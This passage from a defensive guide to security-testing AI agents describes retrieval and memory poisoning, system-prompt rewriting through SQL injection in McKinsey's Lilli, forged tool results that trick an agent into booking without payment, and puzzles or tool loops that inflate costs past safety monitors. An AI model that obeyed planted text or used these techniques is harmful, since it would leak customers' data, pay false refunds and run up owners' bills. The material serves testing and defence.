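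The canary should be an invented detail, such as a gift message to an Aunt Petronella in customer A's ticket. The tester logs in as customer B and asks what message came with customer A's order. They leave the name out of the question, since the assistant might repeat it. They also check the retrieval record for tickets that the assistant received but didn't quote.

The tester then removes a support worker's access and runs the searches again. An index that copied the old permissions may keep returning the tickets until its next update. If the assistant saves answers to common questions, the tester asks a question as customer A and repeats it word for word as customer B. A saved answer can leak A's data to B even when the search works correctly.

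Many shops may also rent the same assistant from one software company. Each shop's data should stay separate even if the shops share a database, so the tester needs two test shops, each with its own canaries. The tester asks each shop's assistant questions that match the other shop's documents far better than its own, because a search that doesn't filter by shop would return those documents first.

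Testing only whether users can see each other's files will miss attacks like EchoLeak. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, but a stranger's email could direct what Copilot did with that data. Tighter permissions would have reduced the amount of data at risk, which is one reason Microsoft recommends labels that keep Copilot from accessing sensitive files.

### Two conditions for poisoning

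Planted text changes an answer only if the search retrieves it and it then influences the model. Testers should measure the two separately. The chance that an attack succeeds on a given question is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effective, given that it was retrieved).

Suppose the tester opens a ticket falsely stating that the maker has recalled a certain kettle and that the shop owes buyers a double refund. The tester then sends the assistant 200 differently worded complaints about that kettle. The search retrieves the ticket for 60 of them, and in 24 of those cases the assistant requests a double refund. It never does so when the tester repeats the complaints without the ticket in the data store.

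- Retrieved: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Effective when retrieved: 24 ÷ 60 = 40%
- Overall: 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

Different repairs lower the two rates, so the shop can't work out which part to repair from the overall rate alone. If the shop stops the assistant from searching tickets when it needs refund rules, the retrieval rate might fall to 3% and the attack's overall success rate to 1.2%. If the shop instead tells the model to take refund amounts only from the returns policy, the second rate might fall to 10% and the overall success rate to 3%.

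Some testers measure the second rate by inserting the planted text into the context for every question. This is quicker, but it includes questions for which the search would never have found the text, and the text may be less convincing for those questions. Multiplying that rate by the retrieval rate could then give the wrong answer.

Because the ticket stays in the store, an attacker who writes just one gets a 12% chance of success with each new complaint about the kettle. If 20 customers complain and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets a double refund is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%.

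### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

Zou, Geng and colleagues built an attack around these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They chose 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, picked a wrong answer for each question, and added five texts per question to the collection. Each text had one part that made it resemble the question, so that the search would find it, and another that supported the wrong answer. The table gives the results for Google's PaLM 2 model when the attacker had no access to the search model.

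| Collection | Texts in the collection | Planted texts per question | Wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 5 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 5 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 5 | 91% |

Five texts in 2.7 million is about two in a million. The size of the collection offers little protection because the search ranks texts by how closely they match the question, so a planted text competes only with the few that are already close. The system in these tests gave the model just five texts per question, so if all five were planted, the model received no text that contradicted them.

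These conditions favoured the attacker. Zou and colleagues knew the questions in advance, could add texts freely, and used questions with short factual answers. The models they tested are also several generations old. A newer model may detect that a text contradicts a well-known fact, but it has no independent source for a shop's refund rules. Training against prompt injection may not help much either, because a false statement about a recall contains no instruction.

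*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three agents that look up past cases or documents before acting. One planned a car's driving, one answered questions and one worked with patient records. The researchers planted records that the agent would retrieve only when a request contained a trigger phrase. They report that the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with fewer than one record in 1,000 poisoned, while performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%.

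A tester who asks only ordinary questions would probably not notice such records. Comparing accuracy before and after a suspicious change to the store wouldn't help much either, because the records barely affect it. However, the attacker also needs someone to put the trigger into a request, which is easy if the attacker can use the agent and much harder if only employees can.

ReLeak provides newer evidence in a more realistic setting. The attackers could only send email, and they faced the protections of a product in daily use. They used AI agents to write and test their malicious prompts, so this kind of attack may not take much human effort. However, Infosecurity Magazine gives no success rate, and ReLeak was designed to steal data, whereas PoisonedRAG was designed to change facts. ReLeak therefore confirms that an outsider's text can meet both conditions in a current product but doesn't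 show how often.

An owner can get that figure only by measuring their own system. The tester uses the real search settings, a realistic number of legitimate documents, and questions written by someone who hasn't seen the planted text. They also vary the number of planted texts, because anyone with a grievance can carry out an attack that takes one ticket, while the shop has a good chance of spotting 50.

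### Do attackers have write access?

A common objection to this research is that attackers rarely have write access to a company's documents, which is true for some sources. The shop's lawyers write the returns policy, and a stranger would have to take over a staff account to change it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise say that poisoning a closed collection can require an insider. Testers who plant text in the returns policy therefore learn little about the risk from strangers. An attacker with staff access may also have simpler ways to steal money.

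The objection is much weaker for sources meant to receive text from outsiders. EchoLeak worked no matter who sent the email. In the shop, customers write the tickets, product reviews and delivery notes on orders. A company can exclude these sources from its agent's searches, but an email assistant that ignores outside email is much less useful. The refund assistant also uses old tickets to recognise recurring faults.

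Microsoft reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or SearchLeak, and Cato knew of none for ReLeak. This is decent evidence that such attacks on real customers were rare, at least against Copilot, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records. It is weaker evidence about agents run by companies that keep few records, where a successful attack might go unnoticed.

The tester should therefore start with the sources that strangers can write to, and can then test closed sources. The report should state what access those later tests required, because a customer being able to change another customer's refund is a very different finding from an administrator being able to do so.

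### Does planted text survive in memory?

When an assistant has memory, hostile text it reads once can affect its answers long afterward. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which skews the assistant's future advice. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers. It strongly recommends one, and the company commits millions to it.

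The security company Varonis demonstrated a similar attack on Copilot as part of a group of flaws it named CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, an attacker could prepare a web page that put instructions into Copilot's permanent memory for a user when Copilot summarised the page. The instructions remained after the user changed their password, ended their sessions or registered their device again. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed them on its servers.

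The usual response to a stolen account is to change the password and end every session. This removes an intruder but leaves the memory untouched, so the attacker's instructions keep working after the attacker has lost access. TechRadar doesn't report how often the web page worked. Microsoft also says that in several cases people could no longer reproduce memory behaviour that others had reported, so a test result may not hold for long, whether the attack succeeded or failed.

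To test the refund assistant, the tester puts a harmless preference in a document the assistant will read, for example that replies to this customer should mention lighthouses. They ask the assistant to summarise the document, end the session and check the memory store for a new entry. Then they log in again and ask about an unrelated order. If the reply mentions a lighthouse, the planted text has survived and changed later behaviour. If the entry is in memory but the reply doesn't mention a lighthouse, the text has survived but had no effect so far, and the tester tries several other questions before recording that result.

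The tester repeats this from a second customer's account, because an entry that affects other people is far more serious than one that affects only the person who caused it. The tester also checks whether the customer can see the entry, whether the assistant told the customer about it, and whether deleting it actually removes it. The tester then repeats the same steps with a control account that never saw the document, in case the assistant mentions lighthouses for some other reason.

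### A risk score for retrieved documents

Some owners want a live warning when the agent is about to rely on risky documents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a retrieval risk score for this purpose. For a set of k retrieved documents,

RRS = α₁r(d₁) + α₂r(d₂) + … + αₖr(dₖ).

Here r(dᵢ) is the risk of document i, based on features such as how much the owner trusts its source, whether its wording resembles instructions, how likely it is that someone has tampered with it, and how sensitive it is. The weight αᵢ is the share of the answer that relies on that document, and the weights add up to 1. If each risk lies between 0 and 1, the score does too. If the score is high, the agent could have to ask a person for approval or could lose access to some of its tools.

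Suppose a kettle complaint makes the refund assistant retrieve five documents, one of which is the false recall ticket. The numbers are invented.

| Document | Reliance weight | Risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Kettle manual | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| False recall ticket | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Ordinary ticket | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Staff note | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
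| Total | 1.00 | | 0.330 |

If the shop requires staff approval for scores above 0.5, this refund goes through without it. If the model instead gave the false ticket a much higher weight, 0.60, and the policy a much lower one, 0.05, the score would rise to about 0.63 and a member of staff would have to approve the refund. The documents are the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on the weights, which are difficult to measure.

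Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest weighting each document by the model's attention or by its share of the citations. Attention measures how strongly the model connects each piece of text to others. A company that rents its model usually can't see it, and it's an uncertain guide to what caused the answer. Citations are visible but easier to manipulate. The EchoLeak email instructed the model not to mention it, so a score based on citations would have given the most dangerous document a weight of zero. The tester can instead remove one document at a time and see whether the answer changes. That takes at least five extra runs here, and more if the model's answers vary, which is acceptable in a test but slow and expensive to do for every customer.

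The risk values are also hard to assign. A detector of instruction-like wording would score the false recall ticket low, because the ticket contains only statements. It might also have scored EchoLeak's email low, since Microsoft's classifier missed it. Owners need examples of real tampering to estimate how likely it is, and most have none. A single value also combines the risk of a leak with the risk of tampering, which need different responses. A salary file, for example, is dangerous if it leaks but unlikely to contain an attacker's text.

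Averaging can also hide one bad document among several safe ones. An owner who uses the score should add a rule for the highest risk of any single document, so that in the example above the 0.90 alone would stop an automatic refund. The paper lists estimating retrieval risk and calibrating it against actual harm as future work. For now, a tester can treat the score as one more guardrail and measure both its error rates.

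### Can the owner trace and remove it?

At the end of the stage, the tester gives the owner one wrong answer from the test and asks them to find its cause, without naming the planted document. The owner should be able to identify the passages the assistant retrieved, who wrote the harmful one, when it entered the data store, and which other answers used it. The assistant's own references aren't enough, as EchoLeak showed, so the search software has to keep a separate record. If the shop kept only the text of its chats, it may know that it paid a double refund but have no way to find out why.

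The owner then removes the ticket, and the tester asks the same questions again. Deleting the original often leaves copies behind. The index may still hold the passages, a saved answer may repeat the false recall, and the assistant may have saved a note about it in the memory it keeps for a customer. The tester searches all these places for an unusual phrase from the ticket, but a summary in memory may contain the claim without the phrase. The tester can find those entries only if the system recorded which document each one came from.

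Dehghantanha and Homayoun want memory systems to have such a record for every entry and a way to isolate a suspicious entry or return the whole store to an earlier state. They describe this as a subject for research, so many products will probably lack part of it. A cruder alternative is to restore an old copy of the store. This removes the planted ticket along with every legitimate ticket that customers have opened since the copy was made, and it works only if the owner knows when the attack began.

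## Testing the APIs around the agent: the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

The fourth stage covers the APIs around the agent and the cost of running it. An attacker who can call those APIs directly may not need to trick the model at all. In February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant for staff. CodeWall's agent reached Lilli's database without a login, through a flaw unrelated to the language model.

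### How CodeWall's agent got in

The fullest account is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which founder Paul Price published on 9 March. On 28 February, CodeWall's agent found the documentation for Lilli's API on the open internet. It covered more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved employees' search queries to the database.

That endpoint received its data as JSON, a common format that pairs field names with values. Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But the software copied the field names straight into the database command, so anyone who changed a name could change the command. Error messages repeated the names, and across 15 attempts the agent used these messages to work out how the command was built, until it began to receive real data. CodeWall says this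 took two hours, and Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that it cost $20 in tokens.

Prompt testing would almost certainly have missed the flaw. Whatever an employee typed into Lilli presumably reached the endpoint as a value, and the endpoint handled values safely. The application supplied the field names, so no wording in the chat could alter them.

Ordinary web testing can also miss the flaw. According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers failed to find it for more than two years, and ZAP, a popular free web scanner, missed it when CodeWall tried it. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary on the case, explains that most testing tools change the values but not the field names. Testers should therefore change the field names as well as the values.

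### What the agent could reach and what it took

CodeWall published large figures, but they mostly describe what was within the agent's reach.

| Data | CodeWall's figure | Evidence that the agent read or took it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | CodeWall calls them accessible and doesn't say how many it read |
| Files | 728,000 | CodeWall had the names; whether it could open the files is in dispute |
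| User accounts | 57,000 | CodeWall doesn't claim to have taken passwords |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations | CodeWall says they revealed the assistant's instructions |
| Passages from the knowledge base | 3.68 million | CodeWall says anyone could read them, not that it copied them |
| Employees' search histories | None given | CodeWall says the agent read individual histories, using a second flaw |

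McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (11 March 2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey gave no figures and didn't mention staff chats or prompts.

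Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall describes what its agent could reach and McKinsey describes the access that investigators found. CodeWall says that employees used Lilli to discuss client work, so an agent that read a large share of the chats would probably have read client information. If McKinsey's statement is correct, the agent probably read few of them.

The dispute over the files is harder to settle. CodeWall says the database held a direct download address for them. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* cites a person close to McKinsey who said the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". An authorised tester could check this by planting a canary file and trying to download it.

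The critical commentary points out that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that its totals may be row counts, which a database can report without returning the rows. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended his post before publication, which is some reason to trust the figures, although there is only his word for it. Milliman goes further than CodeWall, stating that the agent extracted all 46.5 million messages, 95 system prompts and the credentials of 57,000 users. The public evidence supports the claims that the flaw was serious and that the agent read some employee data, but not that it stole data on that scale.

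It is also unclear whether this was a penetration test, which needs an agreed scope. CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and Price considers that policy explicit authorisation. According to the commentary, however, nobody has confirmed that Lilli's live systems were in scope, and such a policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a production database. CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their extent.

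### Why rewriting a prompt is worse than reading it

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes this as the most alarming discovery. CodeWall says the injection allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have changed the prompts with a single request. CodeWall doesn't say it changed any, as the security site NHIMG notes, and it published no proof that it could. The endpoint saved search queries, so its database account must have been able to write to some tables, but those may not have included the one with the prompts.

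Reading a system prompt usually does limited harm unless it contains a password or other secret, and some AI companies publish the prompts of their own consumer products. Someone who can rewrite the prompt can change what the assistant tells every user, because the prompt is part of every conversation and models usually give it priority. A poisoned document affects only the questions that retrieve it. An attacker could remove the rule against revealing confidential data or tilt the advice toward one supplier. The company's usual review of new releases wouldn't catch the change because the program's code stays the same.

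CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. The commentary calls this too absolute, because some companies log changes to their databases and keep earlier versions of their settings. To check whether a change would be detected, the tester can alter one harmless word in the test copy's prompt, without warning the staff who monitor it, and time how long they take to notice. The owner then has to identify the change and restore the approved version.

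A safer design gives the customer-facing software read-only access to the prompts and compares the prompt in use with an approved copy. Limits enforced in the tools still hold if an attacker rewrites the prompt.

### Checking the endpoints

Most checks in this part of the test come from ordinary web testing, but two are needed only because the system includes an agent.

| Check | What the tester tries | Would an ordinary web application need it? |
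|---|---|---|
| Undocumented endpoints | Looking for addresses missing from the inventory | Yes |
| Authentication | Calling every endpoint without a login | Yes |
| Other users' conversations and files | Requesting customer A's records as customer B | Yes |
| Starting the agent as someone else | Naming another customer in the request that starts a run | Partly: the flaw is old, but the agent then acts with that customer's rights |
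| Tokens | Using a token after logout, and for things it shouldn't allow | Yes, though the agent adds tokens of its own |
| Display of the model's output | Getting the assistant to return web page code | Partly: the flaw is old, but the model is a new way to deliver the code |
| Stored prompts and settings | Changing a harmless word | No |
| Forged history | Adding an invented tool result to the conversation | No |

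To find endpoints that the owner forgot, the tester records the traffic between the chat page and the server, reads the page's code, and looks for old versions and development copies. McKinsey took Lilli's development environment offline after CodeWall's report. The tester then calls each endpoint as a stranger, customer A, customer B, a support worker, and someone whose login has expired. Testing 40 endpoints as these five callers takes 200 calls, which software can make in minutes. Agreeing with the owner beforehand on which calls should succeed takes longer.

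Failures here can be simple. In a chatbot that LevelBlue tested, the web page contained a fixed token, and the server gave out personal data and API keys without requiring authentication.

The tester starts a chat as customer A, then logs in as customer B and tries to read, add to and delete that chat. Uploaded files need the same test. Long random chat identifiers are hard to guess, but people forward links that contain them and servers log those links, so the server still has to check who is making the request.

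An attacker who starts the agent as someone else can do more damage than one who reads a record. Suppose the request that opens a chat with the refund assistant contains a customer number, and the server accepts it without checking. Customer B can enter customer A's number, and the assistant will look up A's orders and send A's refunds as if A had asked. Like the refund tool, the server should take the customer's identity from the login. Agents may also start on a schedule, when an email arrives or when another program calls them, so the tester tries each route and checks whose permissions the agent runs with. Anyone on the internal network could use several of the agents that NVIDIA's red team assessed.

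A token should stop working when it expires, when its owner logs out and, in most systems, when they change their password. The tester saves a copy and tries it after each of these events. The agent's own tokens need closer testing because they often last longer and allow more than users' tokens. For example, the refund assistant's token for the payment company must permit refunds but shouldn't permit changes to the bank account that receives the shop's takings. Attackers already look for such credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI gateways, which relay requests to models, and lists credential theft among the results.

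### When the browser runs the model's answer

Many chat pages let the assistant format its answers with links or images. If the page inserts the model's text without cleaning it, a user can get the model to return a script that the browser will run as part of the site. This is called cross-site scripting. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes such a flaw in Lenovo's customer service chatbot that let attackers steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in.

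A script that runs only in the attacker's own chat window does little harm, but Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* shows how two other modest flaws made such a script dangerous. The security company attacked a client's live system, then reproduced the flaws in a mock medical assistant. The assistant would return a script on request, and the page would run it. The server never checked who owned a conversation, so any logged-in user with the address could open it. The cookie that held the session token lacked the setting that hides it from scripts. An attacker could therefore put a script in their own conversation and send the link to an administrator. One click would run the script and send the administrator's token to the attacker, who could then take over the whole platform.

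The tester asks the assistant for harmless web page code and checks whether the browser runs it or displays it as text. Then they open the same conversation everywhere else it might appear. The refund assistant passes large refunds to staff, who will probably read the chat before deciding, so a script that looked harmless in the customer's window could run with a staff member's rights. Quarkslab mainly recommends treating the model's output like any other untrusted input and encoding it before display. Server-side ownership checks would also have broken the attack chain.

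### Forged history

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. The server can store that history, or the customer's browser can store it and send it back. The second design is simpler, but it lets the customer change anything in the history, including the assistant's earlier replies and, in a badly built agent, the results of its tools.

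Eurostar, the train operator, had a chatbot of this kind. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, reports that Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners tested it. The server was supposed to accept only messages with a signature showing they had passed its filter, but it checked only the latest message's signature. Donald kept the latest message harmless, rewrote the earlier ones, and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its model. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws. The chatbot had no connection to the customer database, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*.

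A developer of Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking language models, argues on mldangelo.pages.dev that this was not a vulnerability because Donald crossed no security boundary. In the developer's view, a public help chatbot with no tools can only produce different text, and its system prompt is no great secret. This is a fair view of the harm at Eurostar, but the developer agrees that trusting the browser becomes a security problem once the model can take privileged actions or see sensitive data. A tester who finds that a simple chatbot accepts forged history can therefore rate the flaw low and state in the report what would raise the rating, such as connecting the chatbot to bookings.

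*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) works through an attack on an agent that does have such tools. Amit is a researcher at Akamai, which sells security services, and the target is an invented travel agent called Varda. The demonstration therefore explains how the attack works, but it isn't evidence of how many real agents are vulnerable to it.

Varda searches for flights, takes a payment and then makes the booking. Its instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. The attacker infers this rule by making borderline requests and studying the refusals, then learns which tools Varda has and what a real payment result looks like. The booking tool requires a transaction number, which normally comes from the payment tool, so the attacker adds a fake payment result with an invented number to the conversation. Varda accepts it and moves on to the booking.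 Varda has a tool for looking up payments, but its rule requires only that a payment result appear in the conversation.

This is more convincing than a customer typing that they have paid. A model can learn to doubt customers' claims, but it has to rely on tool results to do its job, and a well-made forgery looks the same as a real result.

Amit recommends that every back-end service check the facts itself, for instance by confirming that the transaction exists in the payment database. The booking service should also confirm that the payment came from this customer, covers this flight's price, and hasn't been refunded or used before. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could supply the number of a genuine £20 payment to get a £600 flight, or use one payment for two bookings. The same checks catch transaction numbers that the model makes up when there is no attacker.

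The conversation history needs a separate fix, and the simplest is for the server to store it and accept only the newest message from the browser. If the browser has to keep the history, the server must verify a signature on every message, and the signature should also cover which conversation the message belongs to and its position there. Otherwise a customer could delete a refusal or copy in a genuine approval from another chat. Neither fix stops a customer from typing a new message that imitates a tool result, so the back-end checks are still necessary.

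To test the refund assistant, the tester opens a chat about a £180 order, intercepts the next request to the server and adds a false tool result showing that a member of staff has approved the refund. If the false approval appears in the trace as part of the model's context, the server has accepted a forged record, which is a stage four finding even if the assistant does not go on to issue the refund. If the mock payment service also pays, the refund tool did not check the shop's own records for the approval, which is a stage two finding. The tester then repeats the test with the reference number of a real approval for a different customer's £180 refund, because a refund tool that checks only whether the approval exists will pay.

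## Testing for cost abuse: long runs, repeated tool calls and stolen keys

The other half of stage four tests whether someone can run up the owner's bill or use up the owner's capacity. An attacker can do this without making the agent break a rule or give a wrong answer. If the refund assistant takes 50 steps to settle a simple complaint, the shop pays for all of them.

OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption. It ranks sixth of ten in the current (2026) edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. It was tenth in the previous edition, where OWASP's entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, also covers copying a model by training another one on its answers. That matters more to companies that build models than to a shop that rents one. The entry first advises rejecting inputs above a reasonable size. This is worth doing,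 but a short message can also start a long run.

### Why long runs cost so much

The agent's software resends the whole history to the model at every step. Chatbots work the same way, but a person has to type each new message. An agent can take 50 steps after a single message, which makes its costs harder to control.

Suppose each step adds t tokens to the history, counting the model's output and the tool's result. The model reads t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second and nt at the nth. The total input is

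t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2.

The table uses 2,000 tokens per step and a price of $4 per million input tokens. The last two columns show caching and trimming, two common ways to save money.

| Steps | Total input | Cost at full price | Cost with caching | Cost when keeping only the latest ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.44 | $0.12 | $0.44 |
| 50 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $1.38 | $3.64 |
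| 100 | 10.1 million | $40.40 | $4.76 | $7.64 |

At full price, five times as many steps cost about 23 times as much.

With caching, the provider stores its processed version of the history and charges less to reuse it. The table assumes a 90% discount on everything the model has already read. The cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, but it is much lower. The discount applies only while the start of the history is unchanged and still in the cache.

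Trimming removes old steps from the history, so after the tenth step each further step costs the same. But removing the oldest step changes the start of the history, which loses most of the caching discount. A tester should therefore estimate the cost of an attack at full price unless the provider's usage records show that the discount applied. Trimming may also make the agent repeat checks that are no longer in its history.

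Prices also differ widely between models. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) lists GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the most expensive models, at $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At that input price, the 50-step run would cost $153.

### Inputs that prolong reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text from users but charge for it as output. Kumar and colleagues planted irrelevant puzzles in web pages and files, along with a plausible reason for the model to solve them. The model worked through the puzzles, then answered the user's question as usual.

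The most effective puzzles had many small steps that the model could check. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A problem's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's answer will cost.

In one test, OpenAI's o1 model answered 100 factual questions using Wikipedia articles. The planted puzzle raised its average reasoning from 570 tokens to 7,150, and its accuracy went from 91% to 95%. The largest increase on any dataset was 46 times, from a baseline of only 160 tokens.

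The researchers also tested three coding agents on small programming jobs. The table shows the results of planting the puzzle in a skill file, which gives the agent instructions for a type of task.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 | 795 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 | 622 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
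| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 | 9,175 | 182 | 389 |

All the finished programs passed their automatic checks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. OpenCode's reasoning grew the most, by 12.7 times. Codex and Claude Code used most of their extra tokens on files they wrote to solve the puzzle, so a monitor that counted only reasoning would have missed most of the increase.

Despite these high ratios, the added cost per job is small. At $20 per million output tokens, OpenCode's extra reasoning would cost about 17 cents per job. A poisoned file becomes expensive when thousands of agents read it, or when one agent reads it thousands of times.

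Newer models don't seem to resist these attacks better. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but they don't report how many tokens Fable 5 normally uses on these questions, so it may reason for longer about everything.

None of the three guardrails the researchers tried flagged the attack, probably because a puzzle contains nothing forbidden. Using another model to filter out irrelevant text removed puzzles tailored to the document, but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. The researchers suggest setting the reasoning budget based only on the user's question, which the attacker can't change, but they didn't test this.

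The tester puts a long, harmless puzzle in a delivery note and asks the refund assistant for the same refund 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. They compare the total tokens in the provider's usage records, which should include hidden reasoning. They also send a very long message, a large attachment and a request for an extremely long answer. The software should limit the input, reasoning and output of each call.

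### Tools and documents that cause repeated calls

Limits on a single call don't help if the attacker can increase the number of calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered MCP tool servers so that the agent needed several calls to get an answer it would normally get in one. Until the last call, the server returned a message that the job was still in progress, with an instruction to call again and include a long, useless list. The last call returned the genuine answer. An automated search improved the wording of the server's messages.

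The researchers tested six models on 464 requests from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed one tool. The table shows four of the 12 results, including the largest and smallest increases.

| Model and benchmark | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Tasks completed normally | Attacked tasks with a long run and a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
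| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, ToolBench | 638 | 65,273 | 102 times | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Seed 32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The last column leaves out correct answers from runs that stayed short, so the agents may have completed more tasks than it shows. Mistral Large had the largest ratio because it normally wrote so few tokens. Seed 32B wrote more tokens under attack than Mistral Large and would have cost more at the same price per token.

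These figures cover only output, but the agent's software also has to resend the long lists as input. If the agent makes six calls of 10,000 output tokens each, resending the lists for the later calls and the final answer takes 210,000 input tokens. At $20 per million output tokens and $4 per million input tokens, this adds $0.84 to an output bill of $1.20.

The attack also slowed other work on the same machines by about half on average. A company that runs its own model might therefore notice slow service before higher costs.

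Two safety models that reviewed the full record each flagged less than 3% of the attacks, as did the model under attack when prompted to check itself. Hard caps on tokens and calls limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as possible. An owner should treat a cap as a limit on the loss and still look for the cause. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator with fixed tool results, so the increases could differ in a real product.

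Repeated calls can also have causes other than a malicious server. A document could contain an instruction for the refund assistant to check every order from the past year, or a broken tool could keep returning a message to try again. A very broad request can have the same effect, as it did in Milliman's test.

The tester replaces one tool with a mock that always returns the same unfinished result, then with a mock whose result changes slightly each time. A simple loop detector that stops the run after three identical calls should catch the first mock but will probably miss the second. It would also have missed the attack by Zhou and colleagues, in which each successful call carried a new progress number.

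A better detector also compares a run's cost and number of calls with those of normal runs. If nearly all refunds take 12 steps or fewer, the software could stop at 15 and pass the case to staff. The tester then tries an honest but complicated request, such as a return of eight items from three orders, to check that the limit doesn't cut off customers who need a longer run.

### Stolen and exposed keys

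Someone who steals the key to the model can bypass the assistant and its step limits. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, explains that the security company CrowdStrike uses a separate term, "cost harvesting", for use meant to increase the victim's bill. The checks for both are similar because the victim pays in either case.

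METR, whose stolen key came up earlier, lost $600,000 of credit in three weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how a researcher had put an app online with a flaw that silently turned off its login. The attackers asked the app's agent for its key and got it. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, but nothing capped METR's spending and it had no way to set a limit on the key. METR didn't notice the theft, which averaged about $29,000 a day, because it was so used to running large experiments.

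Other thefts are much faster. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a case from Google's security researchers in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or more than $100,000 an hour. The attacker was supplying model access to a service that resells it for about $60 a month.

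A misused API key can cost a small company far more than it normally spends. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a company of three developers in Mexico that usually paid Google about $180 a month. According to one developer's Reddit post, someone used the company's key to run up $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026.

Some owners don't know that their keys are worth stealing. Developers often put Google Maps keys in the public code of their websites, which used to be harmless. If someone later enabled Google's Gemini models in the same project, the key could also give access to those models, and nobody warned the developer. Willison (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public collection of web pages. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*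 says that Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys, and that Google planned to reject all keys of the old type by September 2026.

The tester therefore collects every key they can find in the shop's web pages, apps and code repositories, whatever its original purpose. With the owner's permission, they check whether each key works by requesting the provider's list of models, which doesn't require running a model.

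The spending cap has to cover the whole account, not just each key. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one group that tried to create more keys after breaking in, and on an attacker who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits. The assistant's credentials also shouldn't be able to create keys or change the billing plan.

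### Cost-exploit susceptibility

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring this risk as cost-exploit susceptibility (CES), the expected spending that an attacker can cause over a fixed period. For an attacker who follows strategy π over T steps,

CES(π) = E[c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(a_T)].

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, c is its price, and E is the average over possible runs. The price covers model calls, computing, storage and data transfer. A wrongful refund is a separate loss, which the tester reports under stage two.

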